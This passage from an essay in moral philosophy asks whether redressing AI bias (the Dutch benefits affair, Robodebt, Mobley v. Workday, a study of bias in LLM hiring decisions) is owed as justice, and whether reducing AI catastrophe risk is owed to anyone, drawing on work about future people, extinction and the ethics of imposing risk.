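Australia's Robodebt scheme, often cited alongside the Dutch affair as a warning about AI, used a crude calculation rather than machine learning. The government began to automate this calculation in 2016. The welfare agency took a person's yearly income from the tax office, divided it by 26, and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight of the year. Suppose a student earned 26,000 Australian dollars between July and December, then lived on benefits from January to June and correctly reported no earnings. Averaging gives 1,000 dollars for every fortnight, including the thirteen on benefits, so the student appears to have hidden income and to owe a debt. The agency left people in this position to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before.

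The complaint against Robodebt was that the government demanded money people didn't owe and had no legal basis for doing so. The scheme hit people with irregular earnings, who tend to be poor, but it wasn't mainly a case of group bias either. In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least 1.76 billion dollars against about 433,000 people and had collected about 751 million dollars from them. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

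The government stopped relying on averaging in late 2019 and announced refunds in 2020. It also agreed to pay $112 million in a settlement that the court approved in 2021. The royal commission then uncovered evidence that officials had known about the scheme's legal problems, and the victims' lawyers reopened the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation, over four times the original sum. Both payments were for the same events, and the main change was in what people knew about the officials' conduct.

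### Mobley v. Workday and bias in language models

In *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, the facts are still in dispute. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs at employers that use Workday's software to handle applications. All of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. Mobley sued in California in 2023, alleging that the software screens people out by race, age and disability.

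Workday replied that employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 the judge let the case go ahead because Workday might be liable as the employers' agent if they had handed the job of rejecting candidates over to it. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications during the period covered by the claim. The ruling didn't decide whether the software discriminates, and nobody had received any compensation.

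The Dutch parents had a right to their money, but Mobley, like the applicant for the landlord's flat, can claim only that his age and race shouldn't count against him. He can't tell from his own refusals whether they did, since he might have lost out on merit a hundred times. Detecting a pattern requires the results of many other people, so no one can tell unless someone makes the company disclose how its software treats different groups.

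Researchers can run the comparison directly on language models. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave hiring tasks to GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several models with downloadable weights. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. The researchers varied signs of an applicant's race and sex, such as the name, and compared how often the models recommended an interview. In simple tests, telling the models not to discriminate removed the differences. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10%, differences of up to 12% appeared. These differences favoured black applicants over white ones and women over men in every model where they arose, and the models' written reasoning showed no sign of them.

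The direction of the bias is surprising given the earlier literature, but a white man rejected by such a model because of his race would have the same kind of complaint as Mobley. Gabriel's argument for corrective measures might justify a deliberate preference for disadvantaged applicants, but it can't easily justify a preference that no employer chose and no applicant could discover. Nobody lost a job because of the experiment, so it establishes only a danger, but an employer who ignored that danger would find it hard to call the resulting errors unavoidable.

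### Stopping, compensating and preventing recurrence

An office has a duty to prevent a wrong from happening again, as well as to stop it and compensate for it. It can fulfil any of these duties without the others. Australia, for example, stopped averaging incomes years before it paid most of the compensation.

The duty to stop applies at once and to everyone affected, and it is often easy to fulfil, although an office may need a replacement for the software. Compensation is owed to particular people, who may waive it, and the amount usually grows with delay. Prevention differs because it protects people who have not been wronged yet. Nobody knows which future claimants a better test or an appeals desk would save from a false accusation, and the office has considerable choice in how to protect them. In these respects prevention resembles the laboratory's work in the opening example, which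 also lowers the chance of harm to people nobody can name. The claim that justice requires dealing with AI bias first is therefore stronger for stopping and compensation than for prevention.

Compensation belongs to Aristotle's corrective justice, which restores equality between the two people involved. The judge treats them as equals, whether a good man has cheated a bad one or the reverse. So a government can't reduce its debt to the families by pointing to the good it does elsewhere. Repair also differs from welfare because it doesn't depend on need. A rich parent who was wrongly accused should get the money back just as a poor one should.

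This explains what the victim should get, but not why the wrongdoer must provide it. Someone else could, as in New Zealand, where a public fund compensates people injured in accidents regardless of who was at fault. John Gardner (2011) argues in *What Is Tort Law For?* that the reasons behind a duty remain when you fail to perform it. If you ought to have paid the family its benefit in March and didn't, you have the same reasons to pay in April and to make up for any loss the delay caused. Repair is the closest you can still come to doing what you should have done. Because the original duty was yours, the duty to repair is yours too. If a charity steps in, the family is better off, but you still haven't fulfilled your duty.

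The duty to repair an injustice can pass to a successor. A company that takes over another generally takes on its debts as well as its assets, and a new cabinet answers for what the state did under the old one. The new ministers can be liable for putting a wrong right without being to blame for it, since blame depends on what they themselves did.

### What one wrongly accused parent is owed

Suppose a mother, Nadia, received €8,000 in childcare benefit and was entitled to all of it. Early in 2014 the software flags her claim, and the office stops her payments and demands the €8,000 back. She borrows the money to repay it, which costs her €2,500 in interest. Without childcare she gives up her job and loses €15,000 in wages before she finds another. In early 2022 the office admits its mistake.

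The office owes her the €8,000 it took and the €17,500 she lost as a result. It also owes her something for eight years of worry and of being listed as a fraudster, though no sum is exactly right for that. It should also correct her record, tell her what happened, and apologise, since it accused her of dishonesty.

The Dutch formula uses fixed rates instead of working through her life in this way. For financial damage, it allows 25% of the amount the authority wrongly denied the parent, which for Nadia is €2,000. For distress, it allows €500 per half-year, or €8,000 over eight years. With the original €8,000 added, the total is €18,000. But the scheme has a minimum of €30,000, so she would get that, as about 60% of recognised victims did. This would cover her financial losses of €25,500 and leave €4,500 for eight years of distress.

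If she had also lost a house, she would have to claim for additional damage. The state offers either standard amounts for particular kinds of loss or an individual calculation, for which parents must show that the benefits affair plausibly caused the loss. Individual calculation is closer to what corrective justice requires, but it is very slow. The government estimated that the committee that used to assess actual damage would have needed at least another ten to twenty years to clear its queue. A parent might reasonably prefer an approximate sum soon to an exact one a decade or more later.

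Paying rough sums can also mean compensating people who were never wronged. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the state had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). If so, almost half of the recognised victims weren't victims, and at €30,000 each they received at least €600 million. Palmen's letter calls the report incorrect and incomplete, because the surviving records show only that the authority sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent replied. Palmen has refused to reopen the cases. Money paid to someone the state never wronged isn't repair, and according to NRC the mistakes also delayed help for real victims. But a stricter test would have rejected more real victims. The first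 quick check already failed to recognise 14,805 parents whom a fuller assessment later accepted.

One case shows how far the damage can spread. A mother received the benefit for eleven years, and over eight of those years the authority reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000. She lost her home twice. *Rechter oordeelt* (van Arendonk, 2026) reports that the state later paid her almost €200,000, all of which went to her creditors. Her three children had received €8,000, €8,000 and €6,000 under a general scheme for victims' children, and sued for their own losses.

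In November 2026 a court in The Hague ruled in their favour. According to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, the court reasoned that the rules on paying and reclaiming the benefit protect the parent who applies for it, so breaking them wronged the mother but didn't automatically wrong the children. The court found that the state also owed the children a duty of care, because it could foresee that recoveries on this scale would ruin the household they depended on. The judges called the case exceptional and said the ruling doesn't cover every victim's child. They haven't yet decided how much the children should get, and there are signs that other problems in the family caused some of the harm.

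Courts have also had to decide how much of a victim's other debt the state should take over. One victim owed €115,129.53 in child maintenance. A lower court required the state to take over €12,361.53, but the Raad van State, the highest administrative court in such cases, required it to take over the whole debt, according to Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *De Staat moet de kinderalimentatieschuld van een toeslagengedupeerde volledig overnemen* (2026).

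Money can't restore some losses. Child protection services took children from some of the affected families and placed them in foster care. The government had promised to review every such case, but the review was on hold in September 2026, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). A 12-year-old girl in that report had been back with her parents for two months. The state can't give such a family back the years they spent apart, but it can give them an explanation, an apology and practical help.

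Delay adds a further wrong to the original one. By the end of 2025, judges had set the compensation agency 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases, and it had missed 14,083 of them. In June 2026 the Raad van State concluded that fines for lateness no longer had any useful effect. The operation returned part of its 2025 budget unspent, so lack of money wasn't the main obstacle. Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported that the foundation handling many of the claims for additional damage was completing about 300 a month in September 2026 and needed to complete at least 675 a month to meet the government's target of finishing by the end of 2027.

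### Whether the software was fairer than the officials

Defenders of automated decisions can reply that people are biased too. Susienka describes the hope, common among AI enthusiasts, that AI will eventually treat people more fairly than officials do. Practices at the Dutch tax office give this reply some support. An internal investigation found that staff had instructions to treat nationality and appearance as possible signs of fraud, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The instructions concerned a separate blacklist, but a parent who escaped the software might have met an official following them.

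Suppose officials used to accuse 10% of honest immigrant claimants and 5% of other honest claimants, and the software that replaced them accuses 6% and 3%. Immigrants are still twice as likely to be falsely accused, but fewer people in both groups are wronged. If the only alternative is to go back to the officials, switching the software off would make things worse, which is a good objection to the view that a biased system must always be switched off. The duty to stop then requires fixing the system or adding proper checks.

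The 6% who were wrongly accused still suffered a loss that can warrant compensation, even if a worse office would have accused more people. They were entitled to a correct decision, or at least to a careful one and a way to challenge it. Similarly, a shopkeeper who overcharges less often than the previous owner still has to refund the customers he overcharges. Gabriel suggests that errors by automated systems may be even more objectionable than officials' errors, because the systems have the potential to do better. That seems right when somebody could have improved the system but decided not to pay for it.

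An automated system can also have a lower error rate than the officials it replaces and still make more errors, because it handles more cases. Before automation, Australian officials started about 20,000 reviews a year of the kind that Robodebt took over. By late 2016, Robodebt was starting about 20,000 a week. At that pace, its error rate would have had to be about one-fiftieth of the officials' to keep the number of wrongly accused people the same.

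Susienka also argues that, even when the software gets everything right, someone facing a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment deserves a decision from a person who understands what it means for them. From this Susienka infers a right to a human decision in at least some such cases. If that is correct, an unbiased system can wrong people too, but this is a complaint about automation and doesn't support premise 1. The Dutch affair also suggests that a human decision isn't worth much by itself, since parents dealt with plenty of officials, who applied a merciless policy by hand.

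### Whether anyone in particular owes the repair

Many people contributed to what happened to the Dutch parents. Parliament passed a strict law, managers chose the warning signs, programmers built the model, officials sent the letters, and for years the courts upheld demands for full repayment over small mistakes. Susienka notes that the distance between the people who make such choices and those who see the results makes it hard to see how many people were involved. If each did only a little, perhaps none did enough to owe anyone €30,000.

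Repair doesn't require finding a culprit, because the parents' claim is against the state, which had a duty to pay them and acted through all of these people. The regulator fined the minister without having to work out which programmer entered the citizenship field. Taxpayers, most of whom did nothing wrong, bear the cost in the end. If they didn't, it would stay with the parents, who also did nothing wrong and have already paid once.

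Private companies are a harder case because no single body is responsible for them all. An employer can say that it relied on Workday, and Workday can say that employers set the criteria and choose whom to hire. Treating the supplier as the employer's agent prevents either from escaping liability by blaming the other. The law also provides for joint liability, under which a victim may recover the whole loss from any one of the wrongdoers, who then divide it among themselves. Acquiring a product rather than building it doesn't necessarily protect a company either. In July 2025 the judge in Mobley's case included applicants screened with HiredScore, software from a company Workday had bought the year before.

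Even these rules will not cover every case. A small firm might sell a biased screening tool to employers who use it in good faith and with reasonable care, and then close, leaving no assets and no successor. The applicants would have lost interviews because of their race, and there might be nobody left who owed them compensation. Any help would have to come from people who had no part in the wrong. On an account like Valentini's, that help would be assistance, unless those people had gained from the unfair system or helped to keep it going.

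## Whether preventing a catastrophe is owed to anyone

If a firm wrongs a job applicant and then closes, the applicant has a complaint but nobody to bring it against. Human extinction seems to raise the reverse difficulty, because somebody may have caused it but nobody would be left to complain.

Barrett uses this point to support premise 2, the claim that reducing the chance of an AI catastrophe is a duty of beneficence. An injustice requires someone who suffers it and could complain of it. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later are never born, so none of them can complain. Barrett concludes that reducing extinction risk is a matter of beneficence, but does not think this makes it less urgent, because Barrett rejects the general priority of justice.

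Barrett's argument concerns extinction and future people, but an AI catastrophe could also harm people alive now, and it needn't cause extinction. For example, a dictatorship might use AI surveillance to make itself impossible to overthrow, a danger that Barrett and Schmidt take from the economist Bryan Caplan. People would go on being born for centuries and would live badly. Catastrophes could therefore affect three groups: people alive now who would be killed, future people who would exist but fare badly, and possible people who would never exist. Barrett's argument is strongest for the third group. Barrett accepts that people born into a society that never protects their rights can complain of injustice.

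### People alive now

A person killed at thirty by an engineered pathogen loses decades of life, and has as clear a complaint as any other victim of a killing. On one view, complaints like this are central to what is wrong with extinction. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) approaches the question using T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The only grounds for rejecting a principle are objections that individuals can make on their own behalf. Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, it would end rational life and civilisation, it would cause existing people pain or death, and it would cause them psychological trauma. Only the last two are objections that contractualism allows.

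Barrett considers the reply that preventing extinction is a matter of justice because extinction would severely harm the last generation. Barrett agrees that many, though not all, extinction events would do such harm, but gives three reasons why this harm doesn't account for the full importance of preventing extinction.

Justice plausibly requires us only to reduce the risk facing a generation to a tolerable level. Suppose, for illustration, that people now face a 2% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, and that 0.1% would be tolerable. Justice to the living would require cutting the risk to 0.1%. Cutting it further, to 0.01%, would be beneficence, and the main reason to do so would be the vast number of future lives at stake.

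That is a reasonable place to draw the line, but it makes premise 2 depend on how big the risk is. Barrett cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the chance of an existential catastrophe of any kind in the next century is one in six. If AI accounts for even a tenth of that, few people would call the risk tolerable, and much of the work of reducing it would be a matter of justice. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny can still classify the work as beneficence, but they would then be relying on a catastrophe being improbable, and the five-step argument was supposed to work without that assumption.

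Barrett also points out that most measures lower the chance of extinction only slightly, so they may look relatively unimportant if we consider only people alive now. Shulman and Thornley are more optimistic. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, they argue that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on longtermism, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use, supports doing much more.

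The laboratory in the opening example illustrates their point. In a country of 10 million people, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million averts ten expected deaths. According to Barrett, the American government is willing to spend about $10 million to save one American life, or $100 million for ten. At that rate, the laboratory would be worth its cost of 50 million euros even if the government ignored foreigners and everyone not yet born. That doesn't mean the government owes the laboratory to anybody, because each citizen would be spared only a one-in-a-million chance of death and would have only a small complaint if denied that protection.

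Barrett's remaining reason is that some measures make sense only for the sake of future lives, such as fail-safes that would stop a near-extinction from becoming a complete one. For example, a shelter might keep 10,000 people alive through a disaster that killed everyone else. If places were assigned by lottery, each of the 8 billion people now alive would have a one-in-800,000 chance of getting in. Hardly anyone could complain on their own behalf if the shelter weren't built, even though it would save humanity's entire future if the survivors could rebuild.

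These are good reasons to think that justice to the living isn't the only reason to prevent extinction, which is all Barrett needs. Premise 2 requires the stronger claim that justice to the living gives us no reason to prevent it, or one too weak to matter. That may be true of the shelter, but it isn't true of a laboratory that tests AI systems for the ability to cause mass casualties, because the people the laboratory would protect first are alive now. The laboratory would also help prevent disasters that kill millions without threatening the species, and Barrett's argument about missing generations doesn't undermine the complaints of those victims.

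Living people might have a further complaint, even about an extinction that killed nobody. McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, discusses Samuel Scheffler's example of sudden worldwide infertility, after which everyone now alive lives out a natural lifespan and humanity then ends. Scheffler thinks that people who knew this was coming would find it hard to see the point of much that they do. If so, whoever caused the infertility would damage an important interest of theirs. McLaughlin compares this prediction with surveys of young people who believe climate change has doomed humanity. They report distress, anger and fear, but generally not complete despair, and much of their fear may be for themselves and their families. Barrett grants that people's interests in what happens after their deaths carry some weight, but doubts that they carry enough to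 explain why extinction matters so much.

Preventing extinction may also be owed to the dead. Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that even if everyone alive agreed to end humanity, they would wrong their forebears, who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, by making those sacrifices less worthwhile. This may be true of a soldier who died to give later generations a better world, but it would be hard to rely on it much in a dispute over a public budget, because the living have a far more obvious interest in not being killed.

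### An asteroid and a catastrophe someone causes

Suppose an asteroid kills all 8 billion people on Earth. Now suppose instead that a company releases an AI system despite clear warnings, and the system kills everyone. The same number of people die and the same number are never born, but only the second catastrophe has a possible wrongdoer. Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, observes in passing that most people may find human extinction obviously very bad, "or wrong, depending on its cause".

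Barrett lists asteroids and supervolcanoes alongside nuclear weapons and AI, and the argument about missing generations applies equally to all of them, because it depends only on whether there are victims. For people alive now, though, the cause matters, because a complaint must be against someone, and an asteroid can't treat anyone unjustly. If a government could have deflected the asteroid and didn't, people might complain about the government. That could be a complaint of injustice on Gilabert's account, if deflecting the asteroid would not have been too great a burden, but not on Valentini's.

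In the AI case, both accounts allow the victims a claim of justice against the company. This is easy to miss because "preventing" a catastrophe can mean either stopping other people from causing one or not causing one yourself. A company that abandons a training run because the resulting system might kill people is avoiding causing a disaster itself, which isn't generosity to the public. Whether the company wrongs anyone if it goes ahead and no disaster follows is a separate question. A government that pays for a laboratory is trying to stop other people from causing harm, so premise 2 is more plausible for the government than for the company.

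Someone who endangers the whole species might also commit a wrong beyond the harm to each victim. McLaughlin examines this possibility for climate change, drawing on Johann Frick's view that humanity has value for its own sake, which gives each generation a reason to keep it going. If Frick is right, extinction would be bad even without any suffering, but the badness would be impersonal, so it wouldn't give any particular person a complaint. McLaughlin doubts that this reason would add much, because the duty to prevent suffering is far weightier and arises in any plausible climate scenario that ends in extinction. The same is true of an engineered pandemic, whose victims would have a complaint whether or not humanity has value for its own sake.

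### Future people who will exist

A permanent dictatorship would have victims who aren't alive yet. Barrett and Schmidt report that many political philosophers think we owe it to future people, at minimum, not to bring them into existence below some threshold of sufficiency or in circumstances where others will violate their rights. It is harder to explain how we can owe them anything before they exist. Floris (2026) tries to do so in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*.

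Floris imagines that people today spend resources on trivial benefits for themselves instead of on limiting climate change. Their choice would badly affect people living two thousand years from now, but a generation living a century from now solves the problem, so the people in the distant future never suffer. Floris thinks today's people have still wronged them, because wronging someone consists in failing to give their claims proper weight when you act, whatever happens afterwards.

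If that is right, future people must have rights already. A common alternative is that they will acquire rights at birth, and today's decisions will violate those rights then. Floris replies that this can't explain how we wrong them now, especially if someone later averts the harm. A person also doesn't have to exist now to have a claim on us. We can respect a dead woman's wishes because they were hers. Floris argues that we can similarly respect people in the distant future as "expected persons", people who are sufficiently likely to exist. On this view, they already have rights to things like a sustainable environment and sufficient material resources.

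Expected persons have less stringent rights than we do, however. Floris argues that being likely to become a person matters only because being a person matters, and that if one thing is valuable for the sake of another, the other is more valuable. For example, an opportunity to educate a poor community is valuable because of the education it could lead to, so the education is worth more. People alive now therefore have a higher moral status than expected persons. This inequality is temporary, since future people will have our current status once they are alive.

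Lower status doesn't mean that future people always lose, since their interest in avoiding disaster outweighs our interest in trivial comforts. But if the money would otherwise feed people who have long gone hungry, and the interests on each side are equally weighty, Floris would feed the hungry. If Floris is right, someone weighing AI bias against catastrophic risk can put the wrongly accused families ahead of distant generations without treating the later people's claims as matters of beneficence. Both groups would have claims of justice, but the families' claims would be more stringent, at least where the interests at stake were equal.

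The weakest step concerns people whose existence depends on what we do, a difficulty Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose that in 2030 a government lets companies sell surveillance tools without restriction, and a century later a regime uses them to control everyone. Lia, born in 2130, isn't free, but her life is worth living. If the government had banned the tools, jobs and politics would have gone differently, her ancestors would have met other people or had children at other times, and Lia would never have been born. So she can hardly say that the decision in 2030 left her worse off. She has a complaint against the regime that spies on her, but it is less clear that she has one against the government of 2030.

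Floris doesn't offer a full solution, and points out that longtermists who think in terms of good outcomes face the problem too. Some of them can avoid it by caring only about how much well-being there is, regardless of whose it is, though Floris notes that this leads to other difficulties. Floris can't avoid the problem this way, because on Floris's account we wrong particular people. Floris relies instead on Rahul Kumar's suggestion that we can owe a duty to someone as a person of a certain type, even if there is no fact yet about who that person will be.

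A builder owes a sound roof to whoever ends up living in the house, and ordinary cases like this make the suggestion attractive. But those people would have existed even if the builder had done the job properly, whereas Lia would not have existed under a better policy. The analogy with the dead fails for the same reason, since a dead woman was a particular person whose identity doesn't depend on how we treat her wishes. Lia could reply that a complaint needn't be about being worse off, and that she had a right to live free of constant surveillance. That seems to be her best argument, though it is odd to complain about a decision without which she wouldn't exist.

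In *Injustice without Victims or Arguments from Generational Overlap?*, Gheaus and Meijers (2025) prefer to argue from the fact that generations overlap. A girl who is five today exists whatever the government decides tomorrow, and she may still be alive in 2110. The government can therefore owe it to her not to create conditions in which she will grow old under a dictatorship or be unable to treat her own grandchildren justly. They think such arguments can justify more duties to later generations than is often supposed, without the theoretical difficulties of accepting injustices that have no victims. These arguments are more secure than Floris's because they start from people who already exist, but they bear less directly on what we owe to people two thousand years from now.

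### People who would never exist

Floris distinguishes expected persons from merely possible ones, who might exist but won't. Extinction makes this distinction hard to apply. Suppose a company is considering a gamble that would almost certainly end humanity. Before the decision, people in the 23rd century are likely to exist, so they seem to have rights against the company. If it goes ahead, they become very unlikely to exist and lose the basis for those rights. It would be strange if the company could escape its duties to them by making the gamble more dangerous. One could avoid this result by judging their status by how likely they were to exist before the decision, but they would still need a right to be born, and Floris doesn't argue for one.

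*On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) reports an argument by Finneron-Burns against such a right. Finneron-Burns argues that wronging someone involves failing to take their interests into account, and that a principle allowing us not to create a person imposes no burden on them, because if we follow it, that person never exists. On this view, only people who did, do or will exist can be wronged.

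Beard and Kaczmarek reply that someone's interests include benefits as well as burdens. They draw on Parfit's late view that coming into existence can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing. If we choose not to create someone who would have had a happy life, we fail to do something good for them, and Beard and Kaczmarek think this could be a ground for complaint. They prefer this to the view that never existing is as bad for someone as a life with nothing good or bad in it. That view would give every unborn person a strong objection to any policy under which they weren't born, and since almost any policy affects who is born, almost no policy would be acceptable.

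They also allow that possible people's claims to be created might be weaker than the claims of existing people, so even an enormous benefit to possible people need not outweigh a smaller one to someone alive. They admit that they can't force a contractualist to accept such claims at all.

Even weak claims seem hard to believe in. If a couple who would have had a happy child decide not to have one, most people would say that they wrong nobody, not that they slightly wrong a possible child and have a good excuse. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that creating someone with a miserable life wrongs that person, so we can't dismiss a claim merely because it concerns being brought into existence. But unlike the miserable person, the happy child never exists to have a complaint. Barrett's argument seems right about possible people, and for them premise 2 holds.

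### Cutting the risk by one in a thousand

Suppose a safety programme lowers the chance of extinction this year by one in a thousand. With 8 billion people alive, it averts 8 million expected deaths. Barrett uses an estimate of 10<sup>14</sup>, or a hundred trillion, for the number of future people, which assumes that humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. A thousandth of that is 100 billion expected future lives, or 12,500 for each death averted among the living. The views above classify the two benefits differently:

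| View | Averting 8 million expected deaths | Making possible 100 billion expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett | Justice, plausibly until the risk is tolerable; beneficence beyond that | Beneficence |
| Finneron-Burns | Counts, because the living can object | Doesn't count |
| Floris | Living people's rights, at full stringency | Unclear, and less stringent if it is justice at all |
| Beard and Kaczmarek | Counts, because the living can object | May also count, perhaps with less weight |

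On Barrett's view, more than 99.9% of the expected benefit is a matter of beneficence, so premise 2 looks nearly right if we count lives. But the size of that benefit doesn't reduce the benefit that is a matter of justice. If a factory's new filter saves 100 neighbours from poisoning and also happens to make life more pleasant for a million people downwind, the neighbours' claim is as strong as it would be if no one downwind benefited.

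The larger figure is also much less certain than the smaller one. Barrett and Schmidt note that preventing extinction now gains little in the very long run if the danger stays high afterwards. The figure of 10<sup>14</sup> equals 100 million births a year for a million years. If humanity could expect to last only another thousand years, the programme would make possible 100 million expected lives instead of 100 billion, but the 8 million expected deaths would not change.

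The classification changes if the programme instead lowers the chance of a permanent dictatorship by one in a thousand. The hundred trillion people would then exist either way, and Barrett would accept that those living under the dictatorship could complain of injustice. Combined with premise 3, that justice is more stringent than beneficence, this implies that sparing future people an unjust life takes priority over ensuring that there are any future people, setting aside effects on people already alive. That would be so even if the future people's lives were well worth living despite the injustice. Barrett avoids this uncomfortable result by rejecting the priority of justice, but the argument for putting AI bias first depends on that priority.

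The figure of 8 million is a sum across everyone, so no individual can complain of it. Each of the 8 billion people can complain only of the extra one-in-a-thousand chance of being killed this year that they face without the programme. The programme would still give each of them a thousand times the protection that the laboratory would give each citizen. Few people would let a neighbour impose a one-in-a-thousand risk of death on them without asking what right the neighbour had to do so.

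## Whether exposing people to a risk wrongs them

A woman is asleep when her housemate comes in with a revolver. The housemate loads one of the six chambers, spins the cylinder, aims at the woman's head and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire. The housemate leaves content and never does it again, and the woman never finds out.

Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, uses a case like this to illustrate what the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called pure risk, an imposed risk that never turns into harm. Many people think the housemate wronged the sleeper and wasn't merely reckless. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, points to several signs that such a game infringes the victim's rights. No amount of pleasure could justify it. A visitor who walked in could legitimately have used even extreme force to stop it, and the housemate could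 legitimately be punished, perhaps severely.

Nobody has yet died in an AI catastrophe, and perhaps nobody will. If people can complain only of harm they have suffered, those now exposed to the danger have no complaint, and reducing it looks like a favour to them, as premise 2 implies. But if the housemate wronged the sleeper, this reasoning fails, because people can then complain of more than the harm they have suffered.

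### Whether the risk was itself a harm

The simplest explanation would be that the housemate did harm her, because being at risk is itself bad for a person. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, calls this the Harm View. If true, it would help explain why her right against being put at risk is strong. As Bowen points out, many theories hold that a right is stronger the worse it would be for you if someone ignored it, which is why your right against torture is stronger than your right against a slap. These theories have trouble explaining the strength of the sleeper's right if roulette does her no harm.

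On the usual definition, though, an event harms you only if it leaves you worse off than you would otherwise have been, and the sleeper's life goes on just as it would have without the game. A defender of the Harm View can reply that the sleeper wanted not to be at risk and that the housemate frustrated this desire. Stephen Perry objects that people can want almost anything, so the game wouldn't harm a sleeper who didn't mind. Bowen thinks the defender can accept that result, but argues on other grounds that risk is harmful in at most a small range of cases, too few to explain why risk matters morally.

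The housemate may have wronged her without harming her. Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* describes Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Beth wrongs Adam on several plausible accounts, but whether she also harms him is a further question.

Risking harm to someone may wrong them even if they were never in real danger. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, imagines two people who find a pistol on a table and don't know whether it is loaded. One of them picks it up on a whim, aims at the other and pulls the trigger. The pistol turns out to be unloaded, so the other person was never in danger. Pulling the trigger was still wrong, because a reasonable person would have had to assume that the pistol might be loaded. If that is right, a company that released an AI system despite good evidence that it might kill people could not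 clear itself by later showing that the system had been harmless.

### Five accounts of the wrong

If harm doesn't explain why exposing someone to a risk can wrong them, we need another explanation. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) compares four and proposes a fifth. A good explanation should show why the housemate wronged the sleeper without also condemning a careful driver, who exposes strangers to a small risk of death every day.

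On Aaron James's account, people have a basic interest in avoiding risk, especially when they can't control their exposure to it. One way to respect this interest is to let them decide whether to put the gun to their own head, a choice the sleeper didn't have. But pedestrians don't control the drivers who pass them either, so a lack of control isn't enough to make a risk wrongful. James has a further test for risks that arise when many people do ordinary things. According to *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* (2017), it requires whatever precautions are reasonably available to make the balance of benefits and risks favourable for each person at risk. Careful driving could pass, since pedestrians also depend on ambulances and deliveries. Roulette fails because the sleeper bears a risk purely for someone else's amusement, but that objection has little to do with control.

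Rahul Kumar thinks a drunk driver wrongs a pedestrian by breaching her legitimate expectation that drivers will keep the risk within limits she could reasonably agree to. The housemate breaches a similar expectation, and the careful driver doesn't. This gives the right answer in both cases, but it relies on our already knowing what to expect of drivers and housemates. When cars were new, a driver and a pedestrian might have disagreed about which speeds were acceptable, and to settle that they would have needed to know what she could reasonably agree to. The same difficulty arises with any new technology.

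John Oberdiek argues that risk narrows the range of acceptable options a person needs to live autonomously. A hidden trap does the same, since it leaves you fewer safe ways to walk even if you don't know it is there. In one of his examples, every red car of a certain model explodes in use and the blue ones don't, so a buyer has lost the option of a red one.

This fits the sleeper poorly, because she wasn't about to choose anything and could do everything after the click that she could do before. A review in Jotwell (2013) objects that risk "limits" options only metaphorically. Steigleder adds a case in which a toxin makes ill only people with a certain bodily trait, who are a quarter of those exposed. The others lose no safe option, because the toxin was never going to affect them, yet exposing them seems wrong when nobody knows who has the trait. Losing options also isn't always a wrong.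 Roadworks force people to walk round holes in the pavement, but nobody has a complaint if the holes are visible and fenced off. The careful driver also makes some ways of crossing the road slightly less safe, so Oberdiek still has to say which losses matter.

Maria Paola Ferretti replaces autonomy with freedom, understood as the range of things a person could do, in combination, without external obstacles. Imposing a risk removes some of these combinations. Ferretti holds that respecting people as moral agents means leaving them a certain measure of freedom overall. Careful driving presumably does this, since it removes very few combinations. But the housemate also removes very few. Closing a road for a week would restrict the sleeper far more than one click of an empty chamber, and it would be a much smaller wrong, if it were a wrong at all.

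Maheshwari and Nyholm think Ferretti overlooks what the others noticed, that one person has taken power over another's life. They explain this with the republican idea of domination. Someone dominates you if they can interfere with your choices at will and with impunity, even if they never do. The standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes but could stop at any time.

One of Maheshwari and Nyholm's main examples is Google's testing of self-driving cars on the streets of Chandler, Arizona, where residents slashed the cars' tyres in 2018. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," his mother said. The boy was unhurt, so for his family this was a pure risk. Maheshwari and Nyholm note that companies had moved their tests to Arizona from states with stricter rules, and that no law required anyone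 to consult the residents. Money alone wouldn't answer the mother's complaint, because the family would be just as dependent on the company after receiving it. As a remedy, they suggest giving people a say in which risks they face and a way to hold those who impose the risks to account.

The account explains the anger in Chandler well, and it also applies to the sleeper, whose life depended for a moment on the housemate's whim. Its proponents accept that it applies to some extent to careful driving and to playing frisbee in a crowded park. They respond that domination is only one reason against imposing a risk, and that the benefits of driving and frisbee outweigh it.

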